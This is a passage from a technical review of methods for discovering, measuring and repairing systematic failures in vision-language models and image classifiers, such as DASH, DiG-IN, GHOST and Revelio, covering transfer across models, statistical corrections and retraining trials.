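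The researchers couldn't check the 44 hypotheses because the kinds of image they described were too rare in the data, and rare kinds are often the ones a developer most needs to know about. The images used for checking also came from the same test set as the groups, so they may have included errors that the participants had already seen, which would make the hypotheses look more accurate than they are.

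### Counts that stand in for coverage

Work on VLMs rarely uses planted failures. It usually reports how often the target model fails and how varied the tests are, but either measure can rise without the method finding more distinct weaknesses.

The failure rate has the most obvious problem, since Jain and colleagues' questioner scored highest when it kept repeating a few templates. They therefore also measure diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a collection effectively contains. To calculate it for n questions, a program compares the embeddings of every pair and puts the similarities in an n × n table K, with ones on the diagonal. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

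Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero. Four identical questions score 1, and four questions with no similarity to each other score 4. Two questions with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

The score depends on what the embedding treats as different. "How many cups are on the table?" and "How many birds are on the wire?" raise the score because they are about different things, but a model that can't count will fail on both for the same reason. Jain and colleagues also calculate the score over all valid questions, including those the target model answered correctly. A questioner could therefore get a high score by asking many varied questions that cause no failures and a few similar ones that do.

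The number of skills has the same weakness, because a skill counts if more than 20 valid questions require it, whether or not the target model fails on them. One skill on the list, detecting clouds, had a failure rate of only 17%. Adding questions can also raise the count, because more skills will then pass the limit of 20.

The two measures can rank questioners differently on how much they explore. In the version of the paper that reports 126 skills for reinforcement learning alone, the Vendi score for that method is 65.0. Fine-tuning the questioner first raises the score to 85.4 but lowers the number of skills to 109, the same as for the untrained questioner.

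Chaudhary and colleagues instead count how many failure modes Revelio finds with a budget of 1,000 answers, and compare this with the number found by random choice. This shows whether the search is efficient, but one fault can produce many failure modes. Suppose a VLM fails whenever a scene contains a distant barrier. If all 29 other concepts were compatible with the barrier and each other, this fault would appear as the barrier alone, 29 pairs and 406 sets of three, for a total of 436 failure modes.

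The diversity measure can be high even when failure modes share a cause. It is the average of 1 − J over all pairs of failure modes, where J is the Jaccard similarity that beam search also uses. {Barrier, clouds} and {barrier, cyclist} share one of three concepts, so their diversity is 0.67, although the barrier causes both failures. For Gemini 3 Flash with medium thinking in driving scenes, beam search and the Gaussian process found more failure modes than random choice, but those failure modes were more alike. The reported diversity was 0.68 for beam search, 0.73 for the Gaussian process and 0.85 for random choice.

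A developer could get a more meaningful count by removing one concept at a time from each failure mode and retesting. If the VLM still fails on the barrier alone, all 436 sets count as one failure. This takes extra tests, but far fewer than investigating each set separately.

### Failures found by chance

A search that tests many candidates on a few pictures each will also report some by luck. Suppose it tests 1,000 candidates on five pictures each and reports those with at least four failures. A candidate with a true failure rate of 50% has a probability of

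P(at least 4 of 5) = (5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 18.75%

because 5 of the 32 equally likely outcomes have four failures and one has five. If all 1,000 candidates have this rate, the search reports about 188 of them, each with an apparent failure rate of 80% or 100%. A rate of 50% may still be a serious weakness, but the report greatly overstates it.

The table shows how many of 1,000 candidates a search would report at different true rates. Revelio uses the more lenient threshold of three failures in five:

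| True failure rate | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | fewer than 1 |
| 20% | 58 | 7 |
| 30% | 163 | 31 |
| 50% | 500 | 188 |

#### Testing again on fresh samples

The simplest remedy is to retest the reported candidates on new pictures and ignore the first results, which are too high because the search selected for them. If each of the 188 candidates gets 20 new pictures and is kept only if the model fails on at least 16, about one will remain. A candidate with a true failure rate of 90% would be kept 96% of the time. The two rounds take about 8,800 answers, while testing all 1,000 candidates on 25 pictures each would take 25,000.

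When Chaudhary and colleagues retested Revelio's findings, the ten worst indoor sets that beam search had found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on only 2% of the new pictures. Chance alone can't explain this drop, because a set with a true failure rate of 2% would fail on three of five pictures less than once in 10,000 tries, and the search tested only about 200 sets. The five pictures in the first test may have been so similar that one mistake counted several times. The question may also have changed between tests, because an indoor scene can match several safety rules and the program selects one.

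Small samples can also hide failures. With random choice, only two driving sets counted as failure modes for Gemini with low thinking, but three of the ten sets in the second test failed at least 80% of the time, so at least one severe failure must have missed the threshold in the first test. Retesting only the reported candidates would miss such failures.

New pictures don't correct mistakes that the pipeline makes every time. If the generator always draws the outlet cover badly, or the judge always miscounts crowded scenes, the false failure will reappear in the second test.

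#### Correcting for the number of tests

A statistical correction makes the criterion stricter as the number of candidates grows. For each candidate, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the candidate were not a systematic failure. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit on the p-value by the number of candidates. This keeps the probability of even one false report below 5%, but it rejects many real failures.

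The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false reports. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 5% × k/m. It then accepts every candidate up to the last one that is below its limit. For five candidates:

| Position | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes |
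| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | no |

The tester would accept four candidates without a correction and only one with the Bonferroni correction. *GH-ESD* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the stricter version of its trend test.

Neither correction can make up for samples that are too small. In a test of whether a failure rate is above 50%, five failures in five pictures give a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. With 1,000 candidates, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.00005, which takes at least 15 pictures, all of them failures. Benjamini–Hochberg would accept candidates with five failures in five pictures only if at least 625 of the 1,000 had this result. A tester who starts with five pictures per candidate therefore has to test the best candidates on more pictures before either correction is useful.

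## Failures that descriptions in words do not reach

Tests with planted failures leave open how often a method misses a failure that is hard to put into words. Most pipelines rely on words at several stages, and a failure can drop out at any of them. Suppose a VLM overlooks pedestrians when the sun is low behind them and one leg hides the other. The table follows this failure through a pipeline:

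| Stage | How the failure drops out | What might recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model proposes scenes | It lists "pedestrians at sunset" but no poses | A separate request for poses |
| Tester lists concepts | The list covers weather and distance, but not the direction of the light | A longer list |
| Captioner describes the errors | It writes "a man crossing a street" | Specific questions about light and pose |
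| Image-text encoder ranks pictures | It gives pictures with the sun behind and in front of the man similar vectors | A different encoder |
| Generator draws the scene | It draws people in mid-stride with both legs visible | Real photographs or a simulator |

Revelio never adds to its concept list, so any gaps in the list remain. A language model is not limited to such a list, but it learned from what people write, so it may share the bias towards salient objects that Jain and colleagues describe in manual testing.

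### Hard to describe or merely not proposed

The pedestrian failure can be described in one sentence, so the difficulty lies in proposing that description and in the models that process it. Other failures are hard to describe even for someone looking at them. Words for texture are coarse, so "rough" covers both tree bark and concrete. Words for geometry rarely specify the degree that matters. For example, "a narrow arch" leaves out how narrow the arch must be to cause the failure. There may be a word for each condition in a combination of lighting, pose and distance, but the description gets longer with every condition, and captioners and encoders tend to lose some of the conditions.

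A tester can check a description by asking someone who has not seen the failures to pick out the new pictures that fit it. If the target model fails much more often on those pictures than on the rest, words can describe the failure, even if no program proposed the description.

A failure can be recorded exactly without being described in a way people can use. When VLTest, a program by Duan and colleagues, edits a picture's grid of codes, it can store the exact edit, for example as "replace 512 with 87". A person can't tell from these numbers that a doughnut's shading has changed and has to look at the two pictures.

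### What DASH found beyond its text queries

DASH provides the best direct evidence of what word-based proposals miss. Its text-based variant, DASH-LLM, and its image-based variant, DASH-OPT, start from the same 50 captions per object. Augustin and colleagues measured the CLIP distance from each failure to the nearest of those captions, and DASH-OPT's failures tended to be farther away than DASH-LLM's.

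For the object "dam" and the VLM LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, DASH-LLM found 4 clusters with 84 images, mostly of waterfalls and water surfaces. DASH-OPT found these too, along with cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench, for a total of 10 clusters with 186 images. The gain was smaller over all 380 objects, where DASH-OPT found 28% more clusters than DASH-LLM for this VLM, 61% more for LLaVA-NeXT Mistral and about twice as many for PaliGemma.

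These clusters can be described in words, such as "cartoon frogs", but the language model did not propose those descriptions. The same is true of other surprising results. When asked about a beehive, LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna answered "yes" to portraits of women, probably because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. Llama, the language model that wrote the captions, may well have learned this meaning, but it was prompted for things that often appear with the object. When asked about a bluehead, which is a fish, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral answered "yes" to blue furniture.

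DASH-OPT searches with pictures and uses the target model's answers to change them, whereas DASH-LLM searches with captions and never revises them. Because the variants differ in both ways, the comparison doesn't show that pictures make better queries than words. A language model that rewrote its captions after each answer might also have found the frogs. The difference in distance also comes partly from the design, since DASH-LLM begins by retrieving the images closest to the captions.

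### Optimising a picture until two classifiers disagree

DASH-OPT builds on *DiG-IN*, an earlier work by the same three researchers (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023). *DiG-IN* searches for pictures on which two classifiers disagree, to find groups that existing datasets lack and that nobody could request from a generator in words.

The method uses Stable Diffusion with a sampler that adds no randomness of its own, so the inputs completely determine the picture. These inputs are the starting noise z, an encoding Cₜ of the prompt and an encoding ∅ₜ of an empty prompt. At every denoising step t, the generator predicts the noise ε to remove, once with each encoding, and exaggerates the difference:

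ε̂ = ε(Cₜ) + w · (ε(Cₜ) − ε(∅ₜ)), with w = 3

For a class y and two classifiers f and g, the program then looks for the inputs whose picture x maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

If f gives "steel arch bridge" a probability of 90% and g gives it 5%, this value is 0.85. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw random noise and encode the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name.
2. Run 25 denoising steps to produce a picture.
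3. Cut 16 random crops from the picture, add a little noise to each and average the two classifiers' difference over them.
4. Trace the effect of every input back through all 25 steps, and adjust the noise and the encodings to increase the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the program has made 15 adjustments.

The crops in step 3 make it harder for the optimiser to use an invisible pattern of pixels, since the pattern would have to work on many different views. In step 4, the program can use a different encoding for each denoising step, whereas a written prompt has the same encoding throughout. The final inputs therefore don't correspond to any sentence, and a person can use only the resulting picture.

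#### How a person learns the pattern

The person compares the first picture with the optimised one and checks both classifiers' probabilities. The objective contains no correct answer, so the person also has to decide which classifier is wrong. It is g if the optimised picture still shows the class, and f if it doesn't. Repeating the process with different starting noise helps separate features the pictures share from accidents of a single run. The person can then guess at a pattern and test it on photographs.

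Augustin and colleagues did this for a CLIP model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each ImageNet class. The second classifier was a ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet, and they checked the patterns on images from the web collection LAION-5B:

| Class that CLIP reported | What the optimised pictures showed | Check on web images |
|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | stone arch bridges | many confirmed the error |
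| Wooden spoon | a spoon on a wooden table | many confirmed the error |
| Waffle iron | waffles | the ConvNeXt was also confident on some kinds of waffle |
| Space bar | a bar in outer space | few images fitted the pattern |

CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name instead of the object the name refers to. Replacing the ConvNeXt with another classifier produced much the same errors, so they probably come from CLIP.

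However, the researchers found the web images by searching for phrases such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table", so a few words were enough to describe the failures once someone had seen the pictures. These examples therefore support the claim that optimisation finds failures nobody thought to propose, but not the stronger claim that the failures cannot be described in words.

A second experiment compares words with optimisation more directly. Four neurons in a classifier each responded to a different kind of water, and the researchers tried to produce pictures that activated them strongly. For at least two of these neurons, pictures generated from the word "water" had little effect, while optimised pictures caused stronger activation than any training image. But "water" is a very short prompt, and one about foam or ripples might have activated them more.

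### Changing a photograph until the answer changes

A visual counterfactual starts from a real photograph and shows a small change that would make the classifier give a different answer. This can reveal geometry that a description would leave vague. In *DiG-IN*, the program first finds the inputs from which the generator reproduces the photograph x̂. A segmentation model then marks the main object with a mask S, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The optimiser looks for a picture x that maximises

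log p_f(y | x) − λ · ‖(1 − S) ⊙ (x − x̂)‖²

where y is the desired answer, λ sets the strength of the penalty and ⊙ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. The penalty applies only outside the object, so the object can change freely while the background stays nearly the same. A similar penalty applies to the generator's compressed version of the image.

The researchers used this to examine the error with stone bridges more closely. CLIP labels 7 of the 50 viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set (14%) as "steel arch bridge". The counterfactuals for misclassified bridges had a differently shaped arch, which in one case raised CLIP's probability for "viaduct" from 0% to 99%. CLIP therefore seems to distinguish the two classes partly by arch shape, and it misclassifies narrow stone bridges.

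The word "narrow" identifies the property a developer should examine, and the pair of pictures also shows roughly how much the arch has to change. This is the clearest case here of pictures adding information to a short description. The explanation still needs to be tested on new bridges, because a counterfactual can change several features of the object at once, and any of them could have changed the answer.

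In a user study, 30 people compared these counterfactuals with those of an earlier method on 30 pairs of classes. They preferred the new ones in 59.5% of cases and the old ones in 18.1%, and rated 76% of the new pictures realistic, compared with 40% of the old. The study excluded cases in which either method had failed to reach a confidence of 0.8. It also didn't measure whether people learned anything about the classifier. Researchers could test that by showing participants a set of counterfactuals and then asking them to predict the classifier's answers on new photographs.

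### Searching a generator's latent space

A counterfactual explains one photograph at a time. To find a pattern directly, a program can look for one edit that changes the target model's answer on many pictures. Some generators compute a picture from a vector s, and adding the same vector Δs to many values of s often changes the same thing in every picture. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, found such vectors, called directions, without labels, including one that removes the background.

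Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, look for directions that make a target model fail. Their program adjusts Δs to minimise

L = L_target + 10 · L_CLIP + 100 · L_SSIM + ‖Δs‖₁

L_target is small when the target model changes its answer. L_CLIP is small when CLIP still gives the edited picture its original label, so it penalises edits that fool a gender classifier by turning a man into a woman. The last two terms keep the layout similar and the edit small. The program learns several directions at once. For each picture, it updates only the direction that misleads the target model most, so that different directions can come to exploit different weaknesses.

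The program searches without words but uses them to name the result. GPT-4 writes a list of attributes, and CLIP compares the change between the two pictures with the change in meaning that each attribute adds to a prompt. In one test, where the edit added lipstick, the top five attributes were "lipstick", "full lips", "lip gloss", "wide lips" and "bleeding lips". Penalising attributes that resemble those already chosen removed most of these near-duplicates. But if the list has no term for an edit, the program can only return the closest wrong one, so a developer should also look at the pictures.

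Wang and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with planted biases. For a gender classifier trained mostly on smiling men and unsmiling women, the method ranked "smiling" first. For an age classifier, it ranked "brown hair" first and the planted attribute, "bangs", second. Brown hair was a real bias in the data, where 86% of brown-haired faces were labeled "young". These biases all have simple names, so the tests don't show whether the method can find a failure that has no simple name.

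*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to VLMs that report absent objects. It adjusts a photograph's CLIP embedding until the VLM is likely to output "yes" when asked whether the object is present, while keeping the embedding close to the original and away from that of the object's name. A generator then redraws the photograph from the new embedding. In one redrawn photograph, a banana's stem resembled the edge of a knife, and several VLMs reported a knife. The method succeeded on 2,816 of 9,423 photographs for Qwen2.5-VL, and in 89% of their responses, people agreed that the object was absent.

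For comparison, DASH's two variants found 57 and 42 failures for the same VLM among 118,000 COCO photographs. Yazdan Parast and colleagues point out that DASH was designed to search a far larger collection for natural failures, whereas GHOST creates new ones. GHOST's 30% success rate is the share of photographs it can turn into failures, not a VLM's error rate on any kind of picture. Each failure may depend on a different misleading detail, so a person would still have to sort the pictures and look for a common pattern.

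DiG-IN can't find failures on images that its generator can't produce. All three methods also need access to the target model's internals to work out how to change the image, so outsiders can't use them directly on commercial VLMs that only return answers. DASH-OPT also needs this access, but VLTest needs only the model's answers.

### Acting on a failure without a description

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that developers must be able to interpret a failure, and that searches through pixels or embeddings often produce unrealistic pictures that nobody can interpret. Searching through a generator makes the pictures more realistic, but the failures can still be hard to interpret. Developers need a description to warn users, tell photographers what pictures to take, or decide where a system shouldn't operate. A cluster of failure pictures is a weak substitute, because people often disagree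 about what the pictures have in common.

Retraining needs pictures and correct answers, not descriptions. A person can often see that a picture contains no knife without knowing what misled the model. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on pictures that DASH had found, with "No" as the correct answer, and nobody had to describe the clusters first. Accuracy on a separate test of such failures rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. But the training pictures came from both variants of DASH, so the result doesn't show how much the unexpected clusters contributed.

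A developer can also measure a failure without describing it. Instead of a description, a fixed rule for selecting pictures can define the group, for example

S = {x : cos(e(x), c) ≥ r}

where e(x) is the embedding of a picture, c is the average embedding of the known failures and r is a threshold. The developer fixes c and r, collects new pictures that satisfy the rule and measures the error rate on all of them, including those the model gets right. The result depends on the encoder. If it barely registers the texture or pose that causes the errors, the rule will also select many pictures that the model handles well, and the error rate may look too low for a systematic failure.

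## Whether failures found on one model occur in others

A developer with a new model may want to reuse failures that others have already found. Whether this works depends on the transfer rate from the old model, A, to the new one, B:

transfer(A → B) = P(B is wrong | A is wrong)

This rate is hard to interpret without B's error rate on comparable inputs not selected for difficulty. Suppose A fails on 50 of 1,000 images, B fails on 300, and both fail on 45. Then 90% of A's failures transfer to B, but only 15% of B's transfer to A. If the errors were independent, the rates would be 30% and 5%. Both actual rates are three times as high, so they differ only because B makes more mistakes.

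For questions about absent objects, the transfer rate also depends on how readily a VLM answers "yes". A VLM that answers "yes" to every question has a transfer rate of 100%, whatever made the first model fail. A low rate is a good result only if the VLM still answers "yes" when the object is present, since a VLM that always answers "no" would have a rate of 0%.

### DASH's images on other VLMs

Augustin and colleagues used DASH to find web images in which PaliGemma or one of two LLaVA-NeXT models reported an absent object, then asked other VLMs about the same images. They also measured how often each VLM recognised objects in ordinary pictures that contained them (the true-positive rate).

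The last column of the table combines the two rates into d′, a measure from signal detection theory that allows for a general tendency to say "yes":

d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(transfer rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A VLM that says "yes" equally often with and without the object has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means it distinguishes the two cases better.

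| VLM | Vision encoder | Language model | Average transfer | True-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | CLIP | Vicuna | 60% | 83% | 0.70 |
| Prismatic | SigLIP | Vicuna | 43% | 77% | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | Vicuna | 56% | 87% | 0.98 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | Mistral | 31% | 83% | 1.45 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | Llama 3.0 | 31% | 81% | 1.37 |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP | Gemma | 35% | 81% | 1.26 |
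| Qwen2-VL-7B | custom | Qwen2-7B | 19% | 85% | 1.91 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | custom | Qwen2-72B | 18% | 85% | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | custom | Llama 3.1 | 11% | 80% | 2.07 |

The two Prismatic models have the same language model but different vision encoders. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP lowers transfer by 17 percentage points, but the SigLIP model also answers "yes" less often when the object is present. If d′ had stayed at 0.70, this shift toward answering "no" would alone have lowered transfer to about 51%, so it accounts for roughly half of the drop.

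The language model matters too. The averages for the three LLaVA-NeXT models aren't strictly comparable, because each leaves out the images found on that model. On the images found on PaliGemma alone, the average transfer rate is 46% with Vicuna, 27% with Mistral and 24% with Llama. The Mistral and Llama versions have almost the same d′ on these images (1.57 and 1.58), so their small difference in transfer rate probably reflects how readily they answer "yes". The Vicuna version's d′ is only 1.23, which suggests that it really is more vulnerable.

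Qwen2-VL-72B has a language model about ten times as large as Qwen2-VL-7B's, but its transfer rate is only one point lower. Both use the same kind of vision encoder, so the comparison doesn't show what effect a larger encoder would have.

How often images transfer also depends on the model they were found on. Images found on the Mistral version fooled the Vicuna version about 67% of the time, but those found on the Vicuna version fooled the Mistral version only 33% to 39% of the time. This difference would arise if the Vicuna version simply made more mistakes, as in the example with A and B. Images from DASH-OPT, which adapts its queries to the target model, transferred less often than those from DASH-LLM in 22 of 24 comparisons, by up to 11 points. The adapted queries therefore seem to find failures somewhat more specific to the target.

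The lowest transfer rates may be too high, because 5.2% of the manually checked DASH-OPT images for PaliGemma contained the object after all. If Llama 3.2 Vision recognises 80% of these objects, it would correctly say "yes" to about 4% of the images. Its measured transfer rate on this set is 10%, so up to two-fifths of its apparent failures could be correct answers.

### A benchmark made of failures that transfer

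Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark, DASH-B, from images that had fooled several models. They pooled the images from all three source models and kept those on which Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 Vision also reported the absent object. For 70 selected objects, two people then confirmed that the object was absent. This left 1,341 images, with between 3 and 50 per object. The researchers added the same number of Flickr photographs that clearly show the object, so a VLM that always says "yes" scores 50%. (They give the total as 2,642 images, although twice 1,341 is 2,682.)

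These are some of the scores from March 2025:

| VLM | Accuracy | False reports | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | 65.2% | 63.0% | 93.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 68.9% | 59.1% | 96.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 71.4% | 55.2% | 98.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 74.1% | 49.7% | 97.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1% | 39.8% | 90.1% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 77.5% | 42.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 23.0% | 95.7% |

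All of these models are now old, so the scores don't show how current ones would do, but they reveal a large problem that POPE had not. On average, PaliGemma 2 3B, Ovis2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision wrongly said the object was present for 4% of POPE's questions about absent objects and 51% of DASH-B's. The larger InternVL model again did no better than the smaller one.

LLaVA-NeXT Llama reported the absent object in 31% of all the DASH images but in 63% of those in DASH-B, which had also fooled two additional VLMs. Some of the difference may come from the choice of objects, but it suggests that certain images mislead many models. It also means that a score on DASH-B overstates how often DASH's findings in general will transfer.

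### Prompts that defeat other image generators

MultiMon searched for collisions in CLIP's text encoder, so the failures it found might not affect generators that use a different encoder. Tong and colleagues tried 27 of its prompts on DeepFloyd, which uses the text-only encoder T5, and on DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder. They judged the pictures by hand and reported failure rates of 70.8% for DeepFloyd and 69.3% for DALL-E 3.

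The prompts came from the figures in the first version of the paper, for which the researchers had picked prompts that led to wrong pictures, so they may transfer better than typical prompts. Even if the 27 prompts had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 85%. Neither percentage reported in the paper corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 27, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some prompts are also hard to judge, such as "a plane flying below the sky" and "a slightly tall building".

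There is no baseline for DeepFloyd or DALL-E 3. MultiMon's earlier baseline of 20.5% was measured on other generators, using pairs of prompts rather than single prompts. Running ordinary captions of similar length through both generators would have given a fair comparison.

Tong and colleagues also reran the whole search with T5 in place of CLIP and found eight patterns, with an average success rate of 77.3%. Several match CLIP's, including negation, homonyms and who does what to whom. The researchers describe two as unique to T5, one involving pronouns such as "he" and "they" and the other involving differences in time. MultiMon had also found a pattern about time in CLIP, but that pattern mainly concerned whether an event is happening or about to happen, while T5's concerns the time of day, such as sunrise and midnight. Changing the encoder therefore removes some failures and introduces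 others, but many of the broad categories remain.

### SABRE's scores as evidence of transfer

SABRE keeps tests that Gemini 3.5 Flash gets wrong, so the scores of the other five VLMs also help indicate whether its failures occur in other models. All five averaged below 32%, which Lan and colleagues take as evidence that the tests expose failures across models. The filter should have put Gemini at a disadvantage, but Gemini still scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, which suggests that most of the difficulty isn't specific to Gemini.

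But the tests may be hard for every model, with or without the filter. Two additional sets of 20 tests each were. No model got more than one right on the counting tests, which showed dozens of objects, and every model scored zero on the tests about positions in a three-dimensional grid. The other models failed every grid test that Gemini failed, a transfer rate of 100%, but if they would have failed any such test, the filter had no effect.

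To find out, Lan and colleagues could run the other five VLMs on the tests that the filter discarded. Suppose one of them fails 80% of the tests that Gemini failed. If it also fails 80% of the tests that Gemini passed, the two models' errors are unrelated and the tests are just hard. If it fails only 30% of those, the two models share many failures. People would have to check the discarded tests as carefully as the others.

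### Kinds of failure that recur

Two models can also share a weakness without failing on the same inputs. Jain and colleagues compared failure rates by skill for three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. With the smaller questioner, the models failed on 58%, 49% and 50% of questions about recognising signs. They failed on 58%, 44% and 12% of questions about small differences, so this weakness was largely gone in the newest model.

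These rates also depend on the questioner. The 8-billion-parameter model failed on only 24% of the smaller questioner's questions about user interfaces, but the larger questioner wrote questions on this skill that were hard for all three models. The results cover a single model family, so other VLMs may not have the same weaknesses.

### Why models fail on the same inputs

*Hidden Clones* (2026) measures how strongly the errors of 17 VLMs from eight families correlate. The average correlation between two models is 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. If two models each have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation of r, then

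transfer = e + r(1 − e)

With an error rate of 20%, a failure found on one model would occur in another 74% of the time within a family and 62% of the time across families, compared with 20% if errors were independent. *Hidden Clones* also estimates that the 17 models carry about as much information as 2.9 independent ones. Shared errors are a problem for methods like AuditDM, which treat the answer that VLMs agree on as correct.

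#### Shared components

In DASH's results, sharing a vision encoder explains little of which images fool a VLM. PaliGemma uses SigLIP, but its failures fooled the Prismatic model with CLIP more often than the one with SigLIP, by 15 to 16 points. The gap was only slightly larger, at 16 to 21 points, for the failures of the LLaVA-NeXT models, which use CLIP. The encoder does affect how often a VLM fails, since the Prismatic model with CLIP was fooled more often in both cases.

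Most errors may not even arise in the encoder. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, trained small probes to detect evidence inside VLMs of an object and its colour, material or shape. They estimate that the evidence was present but not successfully used in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. However, a probe may detect information too faint for the language model to use.

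A shared language model can also cause shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when a Llama model with vision and a related text-only model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, so errors won't necessarily become more independent as models improve.

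#### Shared training data or hard inputs

Shared components can't explain all of the correlation across families. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much this changed the answer probabilities of six VLMs. The blur tended to have little effect on the same questions for different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 within families and 0.37 across them, although the models used several different vision encoders. Zhang attributes this to similar pretraining, but some questions may be easy to answer from the rest of the picture, which would have the same effect on any model. A small effect also doesn't imply a wrong answer, since one model made fewer errors on the MMVP questions where the blur mattered least.

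Whether models fail together depends partly on the input. *SpecLook* (2026) reports that giving two VLMs the same view of an image, without changing the models, raised the correlation of their errors from 0.43 to 0.54. Mistakes in the answer key can also make models seem to fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this for text-only estimation questions and flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so the answer key was not the main cause of the shared errors.

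Two people agreed that the objects were absent from the DASH-B images, so people can tell what the images show. VLMs trained in similar ways still find them hard, either because the images themselves are difficult for VLMs or because the models share training data. Researchers could try to separate these causes by training copies of one VLM on image collections with different contents, then testing all the copies on the same images. If the copies still failed together, overlap between the collections would be an unlikely cause.

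## Retraining models on the failures found

Once a developer has found a systematic failure, an obvious remedy is to train the model on more examples of it. This repair usually has five steps:

1. Choose the failures to repair, such as the slices with the highest error rates.
2. Collect or generate examples of them with correct answers.
3. Add counterexamples, which look similar but need a different answer, and ordinary training data.
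4. Fine-tune the model on this mixture.
5. Test it on new examples of the same failure, on related failures and on unrelated tasks.

Without counterexamples, the model may learn a shortcut during retraining. For example, if a model detects objects that aren't in the picture and is retrained only on questions whose answer is "no", it can get them all right by always answering "no". This shortcut fails when the training set also includes pictures that contain the object.

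Ordinary data protects the model's other abilities during retraining. *VisionPsy-Nano*, which describes training a 460-million-parameter VLM for phones, gives an example from a stage before the targeted repair. Training only on new data lowered the document-reading score from 71.3 to 61.8 and the reasoning score from 52.7 to 47.5. When the developers also included the earlier data and set separate learning rates for the parts of the model, both scores stayed within one point of their previous values.

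The tests in the last step need a control. A set containing only the model's failures has a starting accuracy of 0%, so any training that changes some answers can raise it. Extra training data can also improve the model regardless of its content. A developer can check for these effects by training a second copy of the model on an equal amount of untargeted data. If this copy improves just as much, targeting the failures didn't contribute to the improvement.

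### Teaching PaliGemma to say "no"

Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on images DASH had found. For each object, they sampled 200 images in which PaliGemma had wrongly reported seeing it and added 400 images that contained it. They kept one cluster per object for testing and excluded all DASH-B images from training.

In their first attempt, the images that showed the object came from a web search. PaliGemma then answered correctly on 77.7% of the held-out failures, but it recognised fewer of the objects in Objects365. The researchers suspect that the web images showed each object too prominently, whereas objects in Objects365 are often small. They repeated the training with Objects365's own training images for those objects:

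| Test | Before | Web images only | With Objects365 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures, correct "no" | 0% | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| Objects recognised, Objects365 | 69.0% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| Objects recognised, COCO | 84.0% | 80.4% | 88.8% |
| Objects recognised, ImageNet | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.4% |

The second version improved less on the failures than the first, but it recognised more objects than the original model on all three datasets. The choice of counterexamples therefore strongly affected what PaliGemma learned.

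The second version also did slightly better on two other tests for false reports, AMBER's existence questions (from 93.2% to 95.4%) and R-Bench (from 79.9% to 80.2%). It did slightly worse on POPE (from 87.2% to 86.4%), visual question answering (from 70.4% to 69.5%) and captioning (from 101.0 to 99.2). Augustin and colleagues expected some loss because they trained the model on a single kind of question, and they recommend mixing DASH's images with other tasks.

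Accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, but the starting value is uncertain. It is based on the original PaliGemma recognising 86.4% of the objects that were present. Elsewhere, Augustin and colleagues give this rate as 97.7%, which would make the starting accuracy 62.0% and the gain only six points. The measure d′, which shows how well a model distinguishes present from absent objects, rises from 0.47 to 1.18 if the lower rate is correct but falls from 1.36 to 1.18 if the higher one is. If the higher rate is correct, PaliGemma could have improved on DASH-B just by saying "no" more often. The higher recognition rates on the other three datasets are evidence against that explanation.

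Augustin and colleagues call the trial a small proof of concept. It has no control with untargeted data, such as another copy of PaliGemma trained on the same positive images and 200 random images without the object. PaliGemma probably answers correctly on most random images already, so training on them might help less, but the trial doesn't test this.

### Training on an auditor's questions

Liu and colleagues used AuditDM's questions and images as training data in two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned PaliGemma2-3B separately for eight tasks, with one generated example for every original one. Scores rose on all eight, with the largest gains on questions about charts (from 54.0% to 63.8%) and science diagrams (from 76.0% to 85.3%). On diagrams, the 3B model beat the 28B version, which scored 84.6% after training on the original data.

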